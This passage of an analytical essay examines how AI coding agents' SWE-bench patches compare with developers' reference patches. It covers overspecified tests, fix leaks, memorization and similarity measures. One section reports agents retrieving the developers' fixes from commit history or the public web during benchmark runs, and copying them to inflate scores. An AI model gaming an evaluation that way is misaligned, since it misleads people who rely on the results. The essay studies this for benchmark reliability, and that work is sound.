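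Datacurve, the maker of DeepSWE, tried to measure how often tests reject correct patches. It drew 30 random tasks each from DeepSWE and Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether the patches worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and DeepSWE's rejected 1.1%, though Datacurve's own page gives 25% for Pro. Datacurve has an interest in the result, and the figures depend on a language model's judgement. Still, a large gap is plausible, because DeepSWE's tests don't come from pull requests.

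Wu and colleagues note that Deng and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper on Pro that its tests can reject valid alternatives. A commenter on the LessWrong post later reported checking the whole set, finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and getting no reply after raising this with the project. Another research team has since released a corrected version. According to Aggarwal and Hu, it revises 102 tasks, 75 of them because their tests were too narrow.

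### What happens when only resolved patches are compared

Most comparisons with the reference patch use only resolved patches, which sensibly keeps broken code out of the results. But overspecified task tests also reject valid patches for differing from the reference, so these comparisons can underestimate how much valid agent patches differ from it.

Suppose ten agents fix the shop program correctly, six of them in the two callers and four in `parse`. If the test requires `parse` to return `None`, the four fail. A study of the resolved patches would then find that 100% edited the same file as the developers, when only 60% of the correct patches did.

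The size of this effect on real results is unknown, but the regraded patches allow a rough estimate. If all 1,331 are valid, they make up about 11% of the valid patches from the 30 submissions. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that 92–96% of resolved Verified patches edit every reference file. If only half of these 1,331 patches did so, the share among all valid patches would be around 90%, which would hardly change their conclusion.

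Many of the rejected patches may change code close to where the reference does. A patch that stores `'255'` where the developers stored 255 could well change the same line. Overspecified tests filter patches by names, values and behaviour more directly than by files, so the bias is probably larger in studies of behaviour than in studies of location. A Django patch that returns the submitted date instead of `0-0-0` fails the task tests, so Wang and colleagues would never have seen it, although it differs from the reference in the harmless way they were trying to separate from faults. Including the rejected patches would probably increase the share of harmless differences in their sample.

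Tests that cover more than the reported issue also affect patch length, because they reject some of the shortest valid patches. In sympy-18199, an agent that adds only the missing root writes a shorter patch than the developers and fails. Passing patches must also fix two other issues, so they are likely to be longer. The median model in the study by Goel and colleagues already writes less code than the developers, and the gap might be wider if the rejected valid patches were included.

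Adding all the failed patches to a comparison wouldn't correct the bias, since many of them are wrong. A better check would be to repeat the comparison on tasks whose tests are known to accept different solutions. Aggarwal and Hu identified 157 such tasks in Verified to validate their judges. For each task, OpenAI's annotators had found no fault with the tests, at least 90% of the top submissions had passed, and two passing patches shared on average at most half of their changed lines. However, these tasks are easy, so they provide little evidence about harder ones, where overspecified tests are most common.

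### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published the findings of its audits but not its labels for the individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't remove the 82 flawed tasks from Verified and recalculate the results.

Ganhotra proposes a rule for everyone who publishes scores, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would cover how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what was done to limit solution leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should give a second score for that part. He wants the same from companies that advertise results on their own private benchmarks, where outsiders can't even inspect the tasks.

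## Patches that match because the fix was leaked or remembered

A close match with the reference patch can also be a reason to doubt a result. SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that developers fixed in public, often years ago. An agent may read the fix in the issue text, look it up during the run or remember it from training. Its patch then scores as close to the reference on every measure of distance, but the match is not evidence that the agent could fix a new bug.

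### Fixes written in the issue

People who report a bug sometimes include the code that would fix it. Aleithan and colleagues read 251 resolved patches and found that for 82 of them (32.67%), the issue or its comments contained the solution.

Agents aren't supposed to see the comments, which the dataset keeps in a separate field, `hints_text`. The benchmark's maintainers have stated on GitHub that leaderboard entries may not use that field.

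Aleithan's master's thesis of March 2025, the later version of the study, doesn't resolve this. It reports a higher share, 33.47% (84 patches), and still counts solutions revealed directly or through strong hints in the "issue report or comments". Some of the leaks are real, since at least one SymPy issue contains the fix in the text the agent receives. But a leak that appears only in the comments can't have helped an agent that never saw them, so a third is best treated as an upper limit.

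The thesis gives a higher share for SWE-bench Verified, 38.39% of 112 resolved patches. This may be a side effect of OpenAI's screening for clear issues, which would tend to keep issues that include their own fix.

The human-written requirements in SWE-bench Pro can leak solutions too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of that benchmark, lists 22 tasks with this problem. The requirements for one task identified the function and the block of error-handling code to change. The revised version specifies only how the program should convert one type of error into another. Leaks are hard to judge, though. When engineers checked the flags from an automated audit, they rejected claims of leaked solutions more often than any other kind.

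### Looking up the fix during a run

If a task's container includes the project's full Git history, it also contains the developers' fix, a few commits after the base commit. VentureBeat reports that SWE-bench Pro's containers included the full history. In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the commit history, according to The Decoder.

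Models have also found leaked fixes on SWE-bench Verified. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a Django task in which the model displayed the fix from the repository's history and then edited the function. On FeatureBench, where an agent has to restore deleted code, the model found an intact copy in another directory.

The most detailed count is in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models. An AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed, and concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the commit history for the fix.

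Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again:

| Model | Normal setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. If Opus 4.8 had needed every fix it retrieved, its score would have dropped to about 32%, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks without them. Dan and colleagues saw something similar with a model that had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of the 351.

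Copying therefore distorts comparisons with the reference patch more than it distorts the resolve rate. Opus 4.8's resolve rate was about 14 points too high, but well over half of its resolved patches involved a retrieved fix. Anyone comparing those patches with the reference patches would conclude that the agent edits the same places as the developers and writes about as much code.

How often agents copy fixes depends on the setup. Jain notes that attempts increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. In the revised SWE-bench Pro, which has no fixes in its Git history, Claude Opus 5 contacted a code-hosting site in only 32 of 642 runs with network access. SWE-bench's maintainers have also removed later commits from their containers, but Cursor used older copies of the containers.

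### Fixes remembered from training

Blocking network access doesn't remove what a model learned in training, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specifically ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that Django had perhaps added the parameter around version 4.1.

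OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every SWE-bench Verified task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the answer, depending on what had worked. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and OpenAI's researchers read the examples before publishing them.

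OpenAI published one such example for each model, some more convincing than others. Given only the ID django-11099, Gemini returned the gist of the issue and the complete patch, including the line numbers, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized the fix.

GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of the issue's title, and wrote the same two lines that the developers had added to Django's login code. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before the code that looks for a username under another name, such as an email address, instead of after it as the developers did. Its version would turn away people who log in that way.

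When asked about an Astropy task, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly quoted a comment and four lines of code. However, the reference patch deletes those lines, so they were already in Astropy before the fix. The question also said the issue was about stopping an automatic conversion, which the quoted code performs. Opus had clearly memorized some of Astropy's source code, but this doesn't show that it had memorized the fix.

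OpenAI doesn't report how many reference patches each model could reproduce. On SWE-bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference patch verbatim.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recall the fixes or tests for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the project's code, and checked whether the model produced details that weren't yet in the prompt. Every model tested recalled specific patch or test content for more than 18% of the tasks. Some of this apparent recall may be good guessing, since a short fix gets easier to predict as more of the issue appears. The paper reports no such test on newer tasks for comparison.

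### The exact-match check

In November 2025 the SWE-bench team checked whether agents on its leaderboards were simply submitting the developers' fixes. Its script compares each agent patch with the reference patch in three steps:

1. Remove added comment lines from both patches.
2. Ignore any file that the reference patch doesn't edit. If the agent patch leaves out a file that the reference patch does edit, there is no match.
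3. Look for each hunk of the reference patch, word for word, in the same file of the agent patch. The patch matches only if every hunk is there.

For the shop program, an agent patch with both of the developers' hunks would match even if it also included a leftover script. It wouldn't match if the agent had written `dict()` instead of `{}`. The comparison script also compares the unchanged lines around each edit, so one extra change close to the fix prevents a match.

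Removing comments before comparing patches discards some of the best evidence of copying, because two programmers may easily write the same line of code but will rarely explain it in the same words.

These are the match rates, leaving out one outlier:

| Benchmark | Average submission | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6.7% (about 34 of 500) | 13% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 4% (12 of 300) | 11.2% |
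| Full SWE-bench | 2.45% (about 56 of 2,294) | 4.05% |

HoneyComb's August 2024 submission was the outlier, with match rates of 78.7% on Verified and 87.2% on Lite. It resolved only 203 of the 500 Verified tasks (41%). The reference patches pass the tests by construction, so an agent can hardly match them on far more tasks than it resolves.

The script had used the wrong denominator because it counted all 2,236 patches in HoneyComb's file for Verified, which were apparently meant for the full benchmark. The leaderboard had graded only the 500 that belonged to Verified, and 16 of those matched the reference, an ordinary 3.2%. Nearly all of the other 1,736 must have been copies of the reference patches. The SWE-bench team thinks HoneyComb's makers included them by accident, but it asked for a technical report and never got a reply.

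The team now plans to ask for an explanation whenever a submission's match rate exceeds 20%. This would catch large-scale verbatim copying but little else. An agent that had memorized 50 fixes and matched another 34 in the usual way would reach only 16.8%, and an agent that renamed one variable in every copied fix might have a match rate close to zero.

### Telling memory from coincidence

A verbatim match on a one-line fix is very weak evidence that the fix was leaked or remembered. In django-11099, the task that Gemini recalled, the developers replaced `$` with `\Z` in two regular expressions so that usernames could not end with a line break. A programmer who knows Python's regular expression syntax might well make the same edit. Verified has 161 tasks that need only one or two changed lines, nearly five times the number of matches in an average submission.

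*Towards Generating Functionally Correct Code Edits from Natural Language Issue Descriptions* (2023) reports that between 3% and 10% of the test-passing patches from three older OpenAI models were identical to the developers' fixes. These models may also have remembered some fixes, so the percentages may overstate how often patches match by coincidence.

*PatchBench* (2026), a study of security repairs, treats a similarity score above 0.75 as a sign of memorization. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded that score on 8.3% of its patches when given only the vulnerable code, and on 22.0% when working as an agent with the whole repository. But the model had the same memory in both settings. As an agent, it could read more code and test its work, so it probably wrote more correct fixes, which tend to resemble each other. It may also have found some fixes in the repository.

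A better test would compare match rates by the length of the fix and by whether the task is newer than the model's training data. All the tasks should come from the same projects, and the agent should have no access to the web or to later commits. The results might look like these invented figures:

| Changed lines in the reference patch | Exact matches, older tasks | Exact matches, newer tasks |
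|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 45% | 43% |
| 10 or more | 12% | 1% |

The agent can't have memorized the newer fixes, so the 43% match rate for short ones is how often it arrives at the developers' fix independently. The rate for older short fixes is barely higher. The gap between older and newer long fixes would be much better evidence of memory, because two programmers are unlikely to make the many small choices in a long patch the same way.

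Nobody seems to have published this comparison for complete agent patches, but some researchers have compared old and new tasks in other ways. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave Claude 3.5 and 3.7 only the issue text and asked which files the fix would edit. The models named every edited file for 63–65% of Verified tasks, but only 8–19% of tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new issues.

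This gap exists partly because most Verified fixes edit a single file. If one correct file is enough, the figures are 71–73% and 30–39%. When the models also received a list of the project's files, they did about as well on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025 (82–87%) as on Verified (82–84%), but worse on those from September. So they may have known how the Verified projects arrange their files without remembering the individual fixes.

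*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tries to separate memory of specific tasks from knowledge of the projects they come from. It uses 217 mostly newer issues from the SWE-bench projects and 245 tasks from seven other popular projects. A model that does well only on the old tasks probably remembers them, while one that also does well on the newer issues may simply know the projects. The best model named a correct file for 76% of Verified tasks, compared with at most 53% for tasks from other projects. Either kind of memory could explain that difference alone.

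Chen and colleagues disguised the projects to test for memorization. They renamed files, functions and classes, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Resolve rates on Verified dropped by 6.0 to 14.4 points. On 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, that model resolved 19 (17.27%) with or without the disguise, so the disguise itself doesn't seem to make tasks harder. But the sample is small. The same model lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and a similar loss here would be about five tasks, which random variation could mask.

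## How far the reference patch can serve as a standard

Comparing an agent patch with the reference patch is useful if their differences predict something important, such as whether the agent patch is wrong or contains unnecessary changes. Differences in behaviour predict errors, although unclear issue descriptions make it hard to say how well. Differences in text and size predict much less. The reference patch is also an imperfect standard because it often contains code the fix doesn't need and may be only one of several correct fixes.

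### Behavioural differences and errors

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference patch and found 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 that they couldn't judge. The share of incorrect patches in the sample is therefore between 28.6% (22 of 77), if all 51 are correct, and 94.8% (73 of 77), if none are. Even the lower figure makes a difference in behaviour a reason to look at a patch again, but the sample doesn't show whether it comes close to justifying rejection without review.

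Sampling error adds roughly ten points at the lower end, which is small compared with the 66 points between the two bounds. A larger sample or a better test generator would not help much, because the issues would still leave many of the differences undecided. Clearer issues or answers from the maintainers would narrow the range more.

Leaving out the 51 undecided patches would give an error rate of 85% (22 of 26), but this is probably too high. It is easier to show that a divergent patch is wrong than to show that the difference doesn't matter, so incorrect patches are likely to be over-represented among the 26 decided patches.

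Divergence does provide some evidence that a patch is wrong. Of the 260 divergent patches, 45 (17%) fail at least one of the projects' existing developer tests, compared with 23 of the other 617 resolved patches (4%). This comparison is slightly biased in PatchDiff's favor because PatchDiff looks for differences in functions that those tests call, but the failure rate is still more than four times as high for divergent patches.

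### Choosing patches by similarity

Similarity to a good patch can help identify a working one. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had two fairly small models write 16 patches for every SWE-bench Verified task, then compared ways of choosing one of the 16. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project and wrote its own patch as a stand-in for the reference, and GPT-5 rated each candidate's similarity to it. Another method chose the candidate whose text was most like the other 15.

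| How the patch was chosen | Tasks resolved, Qwen3-32B | Tasks resolved, Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most like the other candidates | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Most like the stand-in patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Best score on a checklist for the task | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By running the task tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Choosing the candidate patch most similar to Sonnet's stand-in for the reference patch closes about two-fifths of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. But choosing the one most similar to the other candidates does nearly as well, so most of the benefit may come from avoiding odd patches. Choosing by the checklist, which Sonnet also wrote after exploring the project, works better than either. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that ranking by similarity puts correct fixes too low when they are written differently from the stand-in.

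The developers' patch might work better than a stand-in, which is sometimes wrong. However, many of the 16 candidates fail the task tests, and telling a failed patch from a resolved one is easier than finding the errors among resolved patches.

A fixed threshold for similarity to the reference patch would work badly. *AgenticRepair* reports that its system repaired 220 of 300 security flaws, but only two of the 298 patches it submitted had a line similarity of 0.70 or more to the reference. Rejecting every patch below 0.70 would therefore reject at least 218 of the 220 successful repairs.

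A model whose patches differ more from the reference can even resolve more tasks. Ceka and colleagues found that SWE-agent's resolved patches had a median edit distance from the reference of 402 characters with GPT-4o and 1,467 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Chen and Jiang's comparison, SWE-agent resolved 116 tasks with GPT-4o and 168 with Claude. Leftover scripts probably account for much of the extra distance in Claude's patches.

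Comparing how programs run has similar problems. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) describes a tool that judges a patch by how much it changes the program's execution. The tool rejected 16 of 194 correct patches written by developers (8%). In ten of these, the program behaved almost as before but ran different statements, for example by calling another method that did the same job.

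### Predicting unneeded code

Goel and colleagues tested whether their method finds code that the developers would probably not have written. They called a code unit *outside-patch* if it was outside every function the reference patch touched. About 18% of the agents' units were outside-patch. They then compared two predictors of whether a unit was outside-patch, the "unneeded" flag (the task tests pass without the unit) and the unit's size.

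The measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen outside-patch unit scores higher than a randomly chosen unit of the other kind, with ties counting as half. A perfect predictor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. The unneeded flag had an AUROC of 0.718, while unit size had 0.478, no better than guessing.

The flag's score is easy to check because the flag is either on or off. It flags 62% of the outside-patch units and, based on the published counts, leaves about 82% of the others unflagged. These two rates average 0.72, but only 43% of the flagged units are outside-patch.

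Whole patches show the same pattern, but the correlations are modest. The share of unneeded lines in a patch has a rank correlation of 0.40 with the share of code outside the developers' functions, 0.25 with the length ratio, and 0.21 with edit distance. Models whose patches are similar in length can also differ in code necessity. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol write 0.86 and 0.84 times as much code as the developers, but their code necessity is 0.922 and 0.887.

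This check uses the developers' patch as the ground truth. Suppose an agent fixes the shop program's crash in `parse`, which the developers didn't touch. Removing the fix brings the crash back, so the flag correctly marks it as needed, but the check counts that as a mistake. Such cases are common, since about 38% of the outside-patch units were needed to pass the tests. Some were presumably helper functions that the fix called, and others may have been valid fixes in a different place. The check also treats a stray debug message as something the developers might have written if it is inside a function they edited.

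The 0.718 therefore measures agreement between two imperfect standards, and there are no human labels yet to check it against.

### Unneeded code in the reference patches

A reference patch that contains a lot of extra code is a poor guide to how much an agent should have written. This is a particular problem on SWE-bench Pro, where Goel and colleagues graded patches by two models and the developers' patches for the same tasks:

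| Model | Tasks | Code necessity, agent | Code necessity, reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 345 | 0.609 | 0.499 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 272 | 0.597 | 0.481 |

In an average SWE-bench Pro reference patch, about half the code units can each be removed on their own without making the task tests fail. On SWE-bench Verified, the share is 14%. An agent that wrote only the half that the tests need would seem to have skipped half of the developers' work. Goel and colleagues therefore call the reference patch a weak standard for minimality on Pro.

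The low figures don't mean that half of the developers' code is useless, since tests for large new features can easily miss required behaviour.

People who labeled developers' fixes by hand also found extra changes in them. Herbold and colleagues estimate that only 17% to 32% of all changes in bug-fixing commits correct the bug. That estimate counts changes to tests and documentation, so their much higher figure for production code is the better guide to reference patches.

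Whole files can be unrelated to the fix too. Herbold and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which 28% and 50% of the file changes in bug-fixing commits didn't help fix the bug, though the study that found 50% also counted pure additions as unrelated. Even at 28%, an agent that edited every necessary file and no others would reach an overall file recall of only 72%. The effect is smaller on Verified, where most reference patches edit a single file.

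Maintainers don't always approve of the reference patches either, as METR's review showed.

### How differently people fix the same bug

Two developers who fix the same bug correctly will often write different patches, so some distance between an agent and the developers is normal. To find out how much of it is peculiar to agents, researchers would need the distance d between correct patches by different people:

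- distance peculiar to agents = average d(agent, reference) − average d(another person, reference)

Nobody seems to have measured how closely other developers' correct patches match the reference on SWE-bench tasks, so the figures in this example are invented. If agents' correct patches shared 60% of their edited functions with the reference, and other developers' correct patches shared 65%, only five points of the agents' 40-point mismatch would be specific to agents. The other 35 points would be ordinary variation among correct patches.

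The closest substitute is DBGBench, a collection of human bug fixes from *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017). Eleven professional programmers and one researcher worked on 27 real bugs in `find` and `grep`, two search tools written in C. For each bug, they received a short report, the code and a failing test. They submitted 290 patches, and two of the study's researchers reviewed each one.

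One bug affected searches by age. The command `find -mtime -2` should list files less than two days old, but it listed those exactly two days old. A function that reads the minus sign also moved a pointer past it, so a second call to the function saw only the number. Böhme and colleagues list four correct fixes:

- save the pointer and restore it after the first call
- give the first call a copy of the pointer
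- give a copy to another function that uses it later
- move the pointer back by one after the first call

They also give an incorrect patch, which restores the pointer only after a minus sign and so leaves `-mtime +2` broken. This patch is probably closer in wording to the save-and-restore fix than the other correct fixes are.

The participants agreed more about causes than about fixes. On average, 85% of them gave essentially the same explanation of a bug, and for most bugs more than three-quarters named the same location as relevant. But for 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct patch used a different approach from the original developers' patch. A typical explanation referred to ten statements, while the median patch changed three lines, so the lines in a reference patch are a small part of what someone has to understand to fix a bug.

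People also wrote many wrong patches that passed the test. Of the 290 patches, 282 passed but only 182 were correct, so about 35% of the passing patches were wrong. This error rate is at least as high as those found in audits of agent patches. However, the participants didn't know the code and were asked to spend about 45 minutes on each bug, so maintainers would probably have done better. More than half of the incorrect patches broke something that had worked before, much like the agents' errors in the sample that Wang and colleagues inspected.

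But DBGBench doesn't measure how far human patches are from the reference patch. With six or seven correct patches per bug, a single unusual one is enough to put the bug among the 18, and Böhme and colleagues don't report what share of the individual patches differed. They also don't report overlap by file, function or line, but someone could calculate it from their published data.

### Agents compared with each other

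Another partial substitute is to check whether agents' patches differ more from the developers' patches than from each other. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 230 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 109 from SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark with more recent issues. They counted two resolved patches as identical if they produced the same code, ignoring comments, formatting and edits to tests.

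| Benchmark | Identical to the reference | Identical to another model's patch |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35–48% | 29–36% |
| SWE-bench-Live | 26–56% | 16–37% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the models' patches matched the developers' patches about as often as they matched each other, or more often. If agents had a distinctive way of fixing bugs, their patches should resemble each other more than they resemble the developers'. Much of the difference between agent patches and reference patches is therefore probably ordinary variation in how bugs are fixed.

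Models that remember the reference fixes could also produce this pattern, because their patches would be closer to the reference. Three of the four models did match the reference less often on the newer tasks, with Claude Opus 5 falling from 48% to 26%. Peng and colleagues think the newer tasks are harder and have more possible solutions. They don't explain why the fourth model, Qwen 3.8 Max, rose from 40% to 56%.

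(These match rates are much higher than the 6.7% average in the SWE-bench team's check for copied fixes. That check covered older agents, counted unresolved tasks and required the surrounding lines to match too. Peng and colleagues also kept only tasks with a single FAIL_TO_PASS test, which are probably simpler than most.)

Older repair tools produced patches closer to the developers' own. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) reports that 74.6% of the correct patches in its dataset were the same as the developers', though 35 bugs had correct patches that differed.

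Duplicate pull requests could provide a better human comparison. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Redundancy, Context, and Preference*, study cases in which several contributors to an open-source project unknowingly submit changes with the same goal. If both changes are correct and neither author had seen the other's, the distance between them is the value the formula requires, and it comes from real projects.

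### Near or far, correct or incorrect

Patches with different code can take the same approach. For a task from the xarray library, the four models and the developers produced five different patches, but Peng and colleagues found only two strategies among them. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 used the developers' strategy, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max used the other. The number of processor instructions needed to run the test differed measurably between the two groups but not within them.

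Both correct cases in the table come from this task, and "correct" means only that the patches pass the task's tests. The incorrect cases come from Wang and colleagues.

| Distance and verdict | Task and patch | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Near, correct | xarray-9682: GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 use the developers' strategy with different code | Differential tests that find no difference from the reference |
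| Near, incorrect | sympy-22714: CodeStory edits the same check as the developers, but switches it off instead of correcting it | A test that creates an invalid point with evaluation off |
| Far, correct | xarray-9682: DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max use a different strategy | Tests of what the issue asks for on new inputs, and a maintainer's review |
| Far, incorrect | scikit-learn-14496: Learn-by-interact corrects only some of the faulty code | A test that tries many fractions for the setting, some of which still cause an error |

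The scikit-learn patch is far from the reference in the sense of low recall, since it leaves out part of the fix.

The Matplotlib task about saving figures does not belong in the table because a test can show how the two patches differ, but not whether a loaded figure needs its canvas.
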